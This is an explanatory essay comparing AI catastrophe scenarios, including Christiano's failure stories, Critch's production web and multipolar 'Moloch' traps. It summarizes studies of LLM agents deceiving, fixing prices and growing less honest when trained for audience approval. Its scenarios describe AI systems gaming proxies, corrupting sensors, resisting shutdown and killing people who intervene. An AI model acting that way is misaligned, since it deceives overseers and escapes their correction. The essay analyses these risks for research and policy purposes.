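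This tidy classification leaves unexplained why cities in Part I keep buying the police system after critics have pointed out that it suppresses reports. The developers' choice of objective doesn't explain this, but competition between companies or countries probably does, and a structural account would start there. Part II depends less on competition, because influence-seekers look harmless until late in the story, so buyers have less reason to avoid them.

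*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by DeepMind's safety team, used a more elaborate scheme. It reviewed published scenarios of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some similarly permanent loss, and classified each by the initial technical fault and the path from that fault to catastrophe.

The possible faults were specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. One possible path was misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with an unintended goal seeks power to achieve that goal. The other was "interaction of multiple systems", in which harm comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop. DeepMind classified Part I as specification gaming that causes harm through the interaction of multiple systems, and Part II as a mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization that leads to power-seeking. It put four other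 published scenarios in the same category as Part II, along with the scenario its own team considered most likely.

Part I therefore got a misalignment label for its cause and something close to a structural label for its path. Neither label deserves much weight. Under DeepMind's definition, a failure counts as specification gaming if even one piece of training feedback rewarded something that a competent, well-motivated AI wouldn't have done. The team acknowledged this as a drawback, and almost any large training set probably contains such a mistake. The team also concentrated on scenarios whose main source of risk is technical and set aside poor human decisions about how to use AI, so a mayor who wants good crime figures was unlikely to appear in the review as a cause. On the path, the team said that it hadn't analysed the multiple-systems case very much and that such scenarios can have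 other technical causes too.

Christiano draws the boundary less firmly. *What failure looks like* introduces both parts as "the most important problems if we fail to solve intent alignment", and adds that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. The line is hard to draw for the police system that fights its own shutdown, because the officials trying to shut it down would see the same behaviour whether it was protecting its complaint figures, as in Part I, or trying to survive for some other reason, as in Part II.

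In a later comment, Christiano went further and described catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". He compared milder versions, such as failing to get AI's help with improving governance, to the failures of an education system. He considers these missed chances to do better rather than existential risks. If he is right, preventing power-seeking would remove most of the catastrophe from Part I, though people might still live with bad proxies for a long time.

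Part II doesn't fit neatly under inner misalignment either. Christiano's worry applies to any process that tries many patterns and keeps the successful ones. One such process is gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network during training. Another is engineers repeatedly adjusting an automated company until it does better. The company could come to seek influence even if no single AI model inside it did, and "inner misalignment" wouldn't cover that case because the term describes one trained system.

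### Armies, persuasion and the use of a label

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled readers about how the stories end. A Vox article had described Part I as human irrelevance, not extinction, and Part II as a social breakdown that leaves behind machines good at persuading people. Shulman thought readers should understand that AI systems would end up controlling armed force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome.

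Christiano agreed about Part II, and said that "influence" there was meant to include control of the military. For Part I, Christiano didn't expect robot armies to be a problem in the short term, because developers could probably train systems not to kill people, for instance by rewarding actions that they predict will lead to videos people find acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the problems would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. Christiano thought the danger that AI kills everyone comes from inner misalignment.

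Shulman pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere described how such a system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he had been describing the problem there, and that the most likely outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would probably fail narrowly, after preventing the most obvious disasters, such as corrupted sensors. Even then, a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. Christiano conceded that Part I could look very brief to an onlooker and that its closing image, of humanity spreading through the stars, was misleading. The post focuses on this period because it is people's last chance to change the outcome.

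On this reading, Part I is more a stage on the way to an ending than a separate ending. Shulman doubted that the stage would last even that long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo things like manipulative click-maximizing, and that people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. Another commenter replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. The commenter added that these systems would be most useful if people could check their solutions, but that supervising AI would then have been fairly easy all along.

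Dai suggested five further scenarios, including one in which AI-powered persuasion makes everyone effectively insane and one in which AI systems merge until a single system controls a country's whole economy. Christiano treated merging as something that would worsen the risks in the post, and mass persuasion as a separate problem that wasn't about intent alignment. Dai would have classified them the other way around, because mass persuasion looked to Dai like an extreme case of getting what you measure. Dai then asked what follows from putting a risk in one category rather than the other, and whether anyone should act differently as a result, but the thread contains no reply.

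In the persuasion case, a label is useful if it identifies whose behaviour has to change. If AI systems manipulate people because their developers rewarded clicks or votes, then making the systems try to help their users should reduce the harm. If political campaigns deliberately use obedient AI to manipulate voters, making the AI more obedient won't stop them and may help them, although Christiano thought aligned AI could also help society deal with such problems. Dai and Christiano may have pictured different people doing the persuading.

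### What researchers thought in 2020

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) records how researchers compared these stories at the time. In August 2020, its organizers wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The organizers asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five explanations: takeover by a single superintelligent system, Part II, Part I, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

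The median estimates for the five scenarios were almost the same, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual estimates varied much more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The question about Part I was also narrow, because respondents were to count it only if neither the superintelligence scenario nor Part II occurred. Anyone who shared Christiano's later view, that power-seeking is what usually makes Part I permanent, would have had to put most of their probability for Part I under one of the other headings. The survey therefore doesn't show how many respondents expected a proxy-optimizing economy as a stage on the way to something worse. It is also more than six years old, and its organizers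 advised readers to treat even the main findings with caution.

### Would people really let it happen?

Earlier technologies give some reason to doubt Part I. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives the example of George Dantzig, the mathematician who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best solution when the goal and constraints are all linear. Dantzig used it to plan a diet and promised to eat whatever diet the computer produced. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and adopted a common-sense diet. The essay argues that people have generally treated computers this way, using them where they work and noticing fairly quickly where they don't. It adds that machine learning was already widely used by the end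 of the 2010s without any particular sign of Part I.

But the simplex algorithm only made recommendations, which Dantzig could check before following them, whereas the systems in Part I act on their own and do most of the economy's work. No earlier technology has done that, so history may be a poor guide. The more recent tests of AI agents support the beginning of Christiano's story, since the agents did exploit flawed measures, sometimes knowingly, but not the end of it, because the auditors caught the agents.

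The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Economists have long studied what happens when people hire agents whose knowledge and actions they can't fully observe. Such agents can earn extra pay, known as agency rents, and their employers get less of what they want. Both losses plausibly grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people with more capable AI agents would lose more but also gain more. Hanson suggests, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with smarter ministers. Part I requires the losses to grow so much faster than the value of the work that people end up far worse off. Hanson knows of no support for this in the economic literature, where researchers usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses.

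Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that economists have studied situations very different from the AI scenarios, so their findings don't transfer easily. That weakens Hanson's objection but doesn't support Christiano's view. Hanson also accepts that agents are harder to manage when more of their information and actions are hidden, and Part I is largely about more and more becoming hidden. The young monarch may do well with clever ministers as long as somebody at court can recognize theft and punish it. The two sides disagree about whether human institutions could still do that with AI agents.

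Other critics think people could keep improving the proxies. Donald Hobson, commenting on *What failure looks like*, argued that in the police example people would quickly notice the longer report form. They would patch each trick they noticed, so the system would need many more attempts to find one that nobody noticed, and the scandals would meanwhile slow the spread of such systems. The AI researcher Rohin Shah somewhat expected Part I to be solved by default, because the story seems to assume that human reasoning won't improve, although AI could improve that too. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, asked why a generally intelligent system couldn't pursue goals that are hard to measure.

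Christiano agreed with Baumann that AI doesn't have to favor goals that are easy to measure. This preference comes from current methods, which mostly try many things and do more of what works. He added that overcoming it would, in some sense, require "solving alignment". On this view, the fault lies in the AI systems, because systems that could pursue the real goals wouldn't need constant patching.

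The reply to Hobson is that patching depends on somebody noticing the problem. Clarke cites CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and which affects officers' pay and promotion. By one account, New York's reported crime fell by 80% while officers put the real fall at about 40%. People eventually discovered the manipulation, partly because outsiders can more or less understand how a human institution works. Clarke worried that AI systems would be harder to inspect. Shah answered that they are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual officers with AI might make little difference, though an AI system that replaced a whole department would probably be harder to understand than the department.

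Noticing a problem may not be enough either. Clarke gives five reasons why society might fail to correct its course:

- Any company or government that gives up its AI systems loses ground to those that keep them.
- Influential people profit from the systems and lobby against regulation.
- The figures look good, so people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
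- The systems themselves resist.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. The parallel illustrates how sensible individual choices can add up to a loss of control, but it is less useful for choosing a label, because the British had their own aims from the start and nobody had trained them to serve the Māori.

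Some readers of Clarke's list objected that most of it explains why people would keep using AI, not why they couldn't improve it. Banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube changed a recommendation system that originally maximized clicks. On this view, only resistance from the systems themselves would make bad proxies permanent, and that resistance is a form of power-seeking. The objection is strong against lobbying and competition taken alone, but weaker against lost skills, because people who no longer understand how a hospital or a court should work may not know what to ask for, even if the AI systems would let them make changes. Clarke also worried that Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but left that possibility for another time.

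## The same economy told as an alignment failure and as a coordination failure

Within a few weeks of each other in 2021, two AI researchers published stories in which a proxy-optimizing AI economy ends in human extinction or something close to it. Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Christiano followed with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had drafted some months earlier and posted after reading Critch's. The events are much the same in both, but Critch mainly emphasizes competition between companies, while Christiano mainly emphasizes what the AI systems are trying to do.

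### Critch's production web

Critch's story begins with several technology companies selling "management assistant" software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. It soon replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives, and companies that automate less fall behind.

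The most automated companies also make deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. An automated builder that needs cement tonight will buy from a supplier whose software replies in a second rather than wait until Monday for a sales manager to call back. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade in a loop with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, which Critch calls the production web. The loop needs nothing from companies outside it, and within a few years most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

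Regulators can't follow what is happening. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers can't build a case either, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The web keeps using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, until nobody can survive.

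Critch then retells the story with different participants, always with the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies spend their money. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and enjoy a boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. In a much faster version, automated trading organizations spread from five to dozens between day 30 and day 60, give away houses to win public favour, and start covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

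Critch wants to explain this sameness. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which participants carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Keeping one person away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere.

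A process like this usually has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In the production web, the control loop is competitive pressure. A company that slows down to consult its human managers loses orders to faster companies and must speed up or close. A later retelling, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), adds shareholders who revolt when returns lag behind those of fully automated competitors. In this version, some governments also require human oversight of major business decisions, but others offer the same companies tax incentives because automated companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

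The control loop adds to the idea of structural risk by explaining how a danger could pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because the other participants' ordinary behaviour cancels out any change that one of them makes. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments as tkgilbert, says the approach starts with roles and market structure before turning to particular companies. This includes whether there are monopolies, whether unions exist and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. For Gilbert, this points towards antitrust enforcement against AI companies.

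Critch's four versions make the concept clear, but he wrote all four endings, so they are not evidence that a real economy would behave this way. One reader objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to being served by machines. If competition is weak, a company could keep its human managers for years. Critch doesn't estimate how strong the competitive pressure is, and says researchers still need to work out what level would be tolerable in a given industry.

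### Christiano's story of good appearances

Christiano's story also starts with an economic boom. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, and automated investment systems finance more of them. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results, such as whether the company pays its shareholders or whether American cities stay safe in war games.

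Then some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that isn't backed by any revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss.

People patch these problems by penalizing advisers heavily for any fraud that comes to light later, correcting the audit figures, auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras. The patches improve behaviour because the systems now also try to ensure nothing looks suspicious next year. But an adviser can satisfy that requirement either by being honest or by avoiding only the frauds that somebody would eventually discover.

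For a while, people could still close the new factories and let experts work out what is happening inside them. Many are frightened enough to want this. But a country that did it alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. So the United States and China both carry on. Governments do regulate, for instance by making drone attacks traceable to an owner, but they strongly prefer measures that don't make them less competitive.

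Warnings gradually become useless. At first, watchdog systems can explain a danger well enough for people to act on it. Later, a watchdog trained to find frightening problems always finds one, and a sceptical auditor always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in a way anyone understands. People stop reacting to both. In the end, machines plant security flaws in the sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The systems then score perfectly on their measures of success, even though people are dead or powerless.

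Christiano did not intend the story as a prediction. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The world goes from slightly strange to changing too fast for people to follow in about three years. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

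Critch asked in the discussion which machines were misaligned, and Christiano answered that all of them were. He said each one searches for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight, which is different from trying to help them. As evidence, he noted that the systems take actions they could easily predict their operators would not want. The financial adviser, for example, can predict that its client will be furious on discovering the Ponzi scheme a few months later. He added that this isn't a story about helpful machines getting in each other's way. He and Critch went on to argue at length about whether the companies in the production web are misaligned in the same sense.

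The title includes the word "outer" because the story assumes that the systems' goals are natural extensions of their training objectives. Christiano considers this assumption somewhat improbable, and he would expect systems with unrelated goals to turn on people earlier.

### Where the stories differ

| | Production web | Alignment failure story |
|---|---|---|
| Objective trained | Productive business practices, roughly "maximize production" | Outcomes that people judge to be good, including after later corrections |
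| Role of competition | Drives companies to automate and, in one version, countries to relax their rules | Stops any one country from pausing, and limits which safety rules it adopts |
| Warning signs | Unexplained abundance, missing paper trails, worried boards | Early frauds that people patch, then alarms that nobody can check |
| Point of no return | When people depend on factories they can no longer shut down | No sharp moment, but roughly when people can't tell real alarms from false ones |
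| Proposed fix | Systems that strongly prefer human survival, and less competitive pressure | None in the story, though Christiano's own priority is aligned systems |

Some writers who compared takeover stories later in 2021 thought the stories differed mainly in how badly the developers had chosen the training objective. They pictured the objective as a window through which an AI system sees the world, with human feedback and measures such as economic output or approval ratings making up the window. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, the window is large, and the world keeps looking fairly good to people even as they lose influence. In his 2021 story, it is smaller and easier to fool. In the production web, it is smaller still, because nobody has trained the companies to seek human approval.

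This explains the two endings rather well. Christiano's machines have to corrupt the sensors because people score them on how things look, whereas Critch's companies can openly let the drinking water run out because that doesn't lower their production.

The comparison works less well for warning signs. A worse objective should cause more accidents, because more kinds of damage fall outside the window, and it should bring the point of no return sooner. But Christiano's story contains the frauds and the corrupted war game, while Critch's companies cause hardly any visible trouble until late on. Cheap goods and generous pensions might make people overlook the accidents, or Critch may have left them out. The comparison also depends on competition. The writers reasoned that if a worse objective produces more accidents, competition must be fiercer to explain why people carry on.

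Critch and Russell (2023) retell Critch's production web story with a different objective in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. The companies now pursue a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. They still threaten humanity's survival, although this time people may manage to shut them down, causing decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. If the revised story is plausible, the exact mistake in the objective may not matter much, but it may still matter that there is one, since neither version gives the companies an objective that includes human survival.

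Critch and Russell also explain the role of competition more clearly. It drives companies to automate internally so that they can act faster, and to prefer trading partners that have done the same. This preference creates a closed loop in which the companies buy from and sell to each other, so neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to look after people. Christiano's story doesn't depend on that loop, although his automated factories do mostly make parts for other automated factories.

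### Two faults and one label

A reader who summarized both stories for a newsletter observed that each contains a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that each would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed.

Christiano's story supports this. With aligned systems, the financial adviser would warn its client about the Ponzi scheme, the watchdogs would explain the real dangers as well as they could, and nobody would sabotage the sensors. The United States and China would still be rivals, but their rivalry alone wouldn't produce that ending. If the two countries could instead agree to stop, they could shut down the factories while people were still able to.

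The two remedies aren't quite equivalent. An agreement to stop gives people time, but it prevents the catastrophe only if they use that time to learn how to build aligned systems or are willing to go on without the factories. Alignment would prevent this catastrophe directly, but it would leave the rivalry in place, along with any other harm the rivalry might do. The reader's observation is also a judgement about two pieces of fiction, so it doesn't show how likely either failure is or whether another story could involve only one of them.

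A classification scheme that gives each catastrophe only one label can hide the benefit of addressing its other causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that AI systems have badly wrong objectives and, if they do, a 50% chance that competition prevents people from stopping to fix them. If catastrophe requires both, its probability is 20%. Solving either the alignment problem or the coordination problem would remove all of that risk, but the scheme might record 20% under misalignment and nothing under structural risk. A government reading those figures could conclude that reducing competition was pointless, even though halving either probability would cut the risk to 10%.

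If the label is supposed to follow the easier fix, the stories' titles don't determine which label to use. Another reader asked Christiano whether AI negotiators could help broker an international agreement to stop development until people understood the technology better. He replied that this might be the easiest way to avoid the failure in his story, although it wasn't the approach he was most focused on. By that standard, there is a fair case for classifying *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as structural risk.

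Critch also allows more than one diagnosis. He compares agent-based and process-based explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. In his post's story about a war, one country's attack-detection system malfunctions and triggers automatic retaliation. An engineer could call this an accident, and more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the malfunction is catastrophic only because each country deters the other by threatening annihilation, so an agreement to step back from those threats would help too. Critch concludes that one event can be both a harmful accident and a harmful agent-agnostic process.

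The 2023 taxonomy is stricter because it places each harm in exactly one of six categories, using a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. The production web has no such group, so Critch and Russell classify the story as "diffusion of responsibility" without reaching the later questions about what the creators expected and intended. If they had first asked whether the systems' objectives matched what people wanted, the same story would have counted as misalignment, and they might never have asked about accountability.

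The category also seems to affect which remedies come to mind. In 2021, Critch suggested both giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure. Immediately after their version, Critch and Russell discuss new norms of behaviour and better regulation, with American food and drug rules as a precedent. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they call for combining technical and policy solutions. They judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions, so they would presumably accept a second label that did either.

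A scheme could avoid the problem by recording the faulty objective and the failure to coordinate separately, much as DeepMind's review recorded a technical cause and a path to catastrophe. This could affect who works on the production web. Critch worried in 2021 that there was almost no overlap between the researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk from AI and those who thought in technical terms about processes like competition. Under a single label, one of those groups could reasonably assume that the production web was the other's responsibility.

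## Multipolar traps and "Moloch"

In both of the 2021 stories, competition pushes companies and countries into choices that none of them would make if they could all decide together. In the well-known 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, in which each participant gains by giving up something all of them value, so all end up worse off. Alexander's image for the trap is Moloch, a god of child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

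### What keeps the traps in check

One of the essay's fourteen examples is an island of rats that have enough food to spend time on art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A group that gives up art to look for food then raises more young than the others, and after some generations every group forages full time. No group has an advantage any more, and no rat makes art. In the same way, a garment maker who wants to pay higher wages can't do so without losing orders to cheaper rivals, and countries buy weapons because their neighbours do.

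If such traps are common, it is puzzling that life isn't much worse. Alexander gives four reasons why it isn't, and thinks technology could undermine each.

- **Spare resources.** While there is plenty to go round, nobody has to give up art to survive. Agents that could copy themselves quickly would use up the surplus.
- **Physical limits.** A slave owner who starves enslaved workers soon gets less work out of them, so cruelty stops paying at some point. Machines don't need food or sleep.
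- **Human needs.** A coffee plantation has to please coffee drinkers and attract pickers. It can stop caring about the drinkers' health if it finds a pesticide that harms them without their knowledge, and about the pickers if it buys robots.
- **Coordination.** Governments, guilds and even groups of friends can agree on rules and punish people who break them. The internet helps people organize, but untraceable markets could put some trades beyond the law, and people couldn't enforce rules on a superintelligence more powerful than all of them combined.

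Alexander's solution is to build a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition. Although his essay is about incentives, this solution depends on solving alignment and on nobody being able to challenge the superintelligence. Alexander suggests that an absolute monarch comes close to being unchallengeable today, but readers objected that monarchs have to keep competing for the support of their generals and officials.

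### Ten firms and a review

Suppose ten firms each pay people to review their AI systems' decisions. A firm that drops the review gains 3 (say, in millions of dollars a year) by spending less on wages and making decisions faster. This also costs all ten firms 0.5 each, because customers and banks trust the industry a little less. If *k* firms drop review, each of them nets 3 − 0.5*k*, and each firm that keeps it loses 0.5*k*.

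| Firms that drop review | Each firm that drops it | Each firm that keeps it | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is 2.5 better off without review, because it keeps the whole gain of 3 and bears only 0.5 of the harm. The other nine firms bear the remaining 4.5. Even the last firm to keep review would go from −4.5 to −2 by dropping it. When five firms have dropped review, those five are still better off than when they started, so dropping it looks profitable at first.

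Nobody in this game has to be mistaken. Every manager could understand the table, and every AI system could be intent aligned and, if its firm asked for advice, correctly recommend dropping review. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI assistants, which can act competently and rationally for their principals and still produce a poor result for the group. This is a very clear case of structural risk because one firm's restraint hardly changes the total, much as in Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes.

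The classification is less clear if the 0.5 loss has a different source. If unreviewed systems do damage because they pursue the wrong goals, aligning them would remove the loss, and all ten firms could drop review and gain 3 each. But if trust falls because no person at the firm can explain a decision to a judge, the trap would remain even with aligned systems.

A fine changes the result if its expected cost to a firm is more than 2.5. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 10. A fine of 2 that inspectors always collect would leave the firms worse off than no fine, because all ten would still drop review and each would end at −4.

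A promise to keep review changes nothing, since breaking it still earns 2.5. A binding contract that takes effect only if all ten firms sign works, because one refusal leaves every firm, including the one that refused, at −2 instead of 0. A contract among only seven firms could also benefit them, since they would end at −1.5 each rather than −2 if the other three dropped review. But those three would end at 1.5, so every firm would rather be one of them.

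Repeated play can also help. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each keeps its review until one firm drops it, after which they all drop review for good. The first firm to drop it then earns 2.5 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. A firm will keep its review if it values next year's money at more than about 56% of this year's. If dropping review stays hidden for two years, the threshold rises to about 75%. Repetition doesn't guarantee that firms keep their reviews, though, because a firm that expects the others to drop review every year still does best to drop its own.

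### Three situations that resemble a trap

One way to recognize a trap is to imagine that a single company buys all ten firms. It would restore review, because dropping review at any one firm would now cost the owner 5 and earn it only 3. In the care home example, an AI system ruined the home without facing any rival. The cause was a measurement gap, the difference between what a proxy records and what people care about, and a new owner with the same records would have made the same mistake. A trap and a measurement gap can also occur together, as when several suppliers compete to sell a city the lowest crime figures.

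Ordinary competition can be a trap for the competitors and still benefit everyone else. Two bakeries that keep undercutting each other both lose profit, but their customers get cheaper bread. Whether the ten firms' choice is bad overall also depends on how it affects people outside the game. If faster decisions were worth more than 20 to the firms' customers, society would gain when the firms stopped review.

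*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play companies racing to develop AI. Each company can work slowly and safely or go faster and risk losing its final reward. In a winner-take-all race like this, how much risk is worth taking depends on how close the rivals are, and the pressure ends when somebody wins. The ten firms, by contrast, drop review whatever their rivals do, and their competition has no end point. Models in the study could also recall the rules well but still lose track of the game or miscalculate expected payoffs, so it is risky to read a strategy into every move.

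### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to compete for people's approval makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

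El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The table gives results for a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. A separate model checked the messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles.

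| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception or disinformation rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model made up a silicone watch case. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in the posts.

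The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger by giving relative increases. Its 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, and the 6.3% gain in "sales" reported alongside it comes from the other version of the training. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

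Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulation. But deception can't explain most of the gain, because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading by the paper's measure. Even if all of them had won, they would account for little more than one of the six percentage points above an even split. A seller could probably drop the misleading pitches and keep most of the advantage. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might also punish false claims, because they can look things up.

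The experiment is also weak evidence of a trap. During training, both competing messages came from the same model, so a monopolist comparing two drafts of an advertisement could have got the same result with the same procedure. The experiment mainly demonstrates a measurement gap between what an audience likes and what is true. In a real market, competition might keep a firm from fixing the problem after discovering it, but El and Zou didn't test that.

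### AI sellers in simulated markets

A price war is a multipolar trap for sellers, but when they avoid it by keeping prices high, their customers lose. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Two agents told to maximize profit over a long period settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, and explained that they wanted to avoid destructive price wars. Agents that maximized only immediate profit priced competitively. We would expect the same difference if the ten-firm game were repeated, because the threat of later punishment matters only to a seller that cares about later profit.

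The high prices were fragile. They fell to 10% above the competitive level when only one of the two agents was patient, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%.

The way a business uses a model can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and occasionally updated a range of possible prices, moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

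Other simulations let the agents talk to each other. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, held a contest in July 2026 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. As with promises in the ten-firm game, nothing enforced the agreement. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. But a simulated year involves many decisions, so the broken promise may not be the reason Sol won.

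Competition could also affect which models businesses buy. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that model as better aligned than its predecessors but worse at making money. It still joined price cartels, though less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating returned with Anthropic's later Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Researchers call the performance or money lost by using an aligned system the alignment tax. If honest models do earn less, a business that buys one may lose ground to rivals that don't. These models differ in too many other ways to show that honesty caused the lower earnings.

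*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to testing Alexander's idea. In its simulated marketplace, sellers had reputations and could also back their claims with warrants, a kind of guarantee. This combination kept deception near zero when sellers faced debt or rising fees. But in a price war, deception rose to about the level found with reputations alone, apparently because rivals' low prices weakened the safeguard.

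All these markets are much simpler than an economy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that many such studies involve only two agents, which interact under fixed rules.

### How much the idea explains

"Moloch" works better as a name than as an explanation. Alexander applies it to arms races, cancer and college admissions, but it can't be used to predict which of these will get worse or what would stop it. Even El and Zou used it for an experiment that a firm with no competitors could have run. The ten-firm game is more useful because it yields definite predictions, for instance that a fine of 3 would preserve review if firms were sure to pay it, but a fine of 2 would not. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured for a real industry's review of AI decisions.

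Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because his essay seems to assume complete selfishness, and suggests that assuming 95% selfishness might be enough to change the outcome. In the ten-firm game it isn't enough, because a firm that gave its rivals' losses 5% of the weight of its own would count their combined loss of 4.5 as about 0.2 and still drop review. To keep review, it would need to give their losses about 56% of the weight of its own. With a little over a hundred firms, each losing 0.5 whenever another dropped review, 5% would be enough. A little kindness can therefore change the outcome when the harm is spread widely, provided that kinder firms don't go out of business first.

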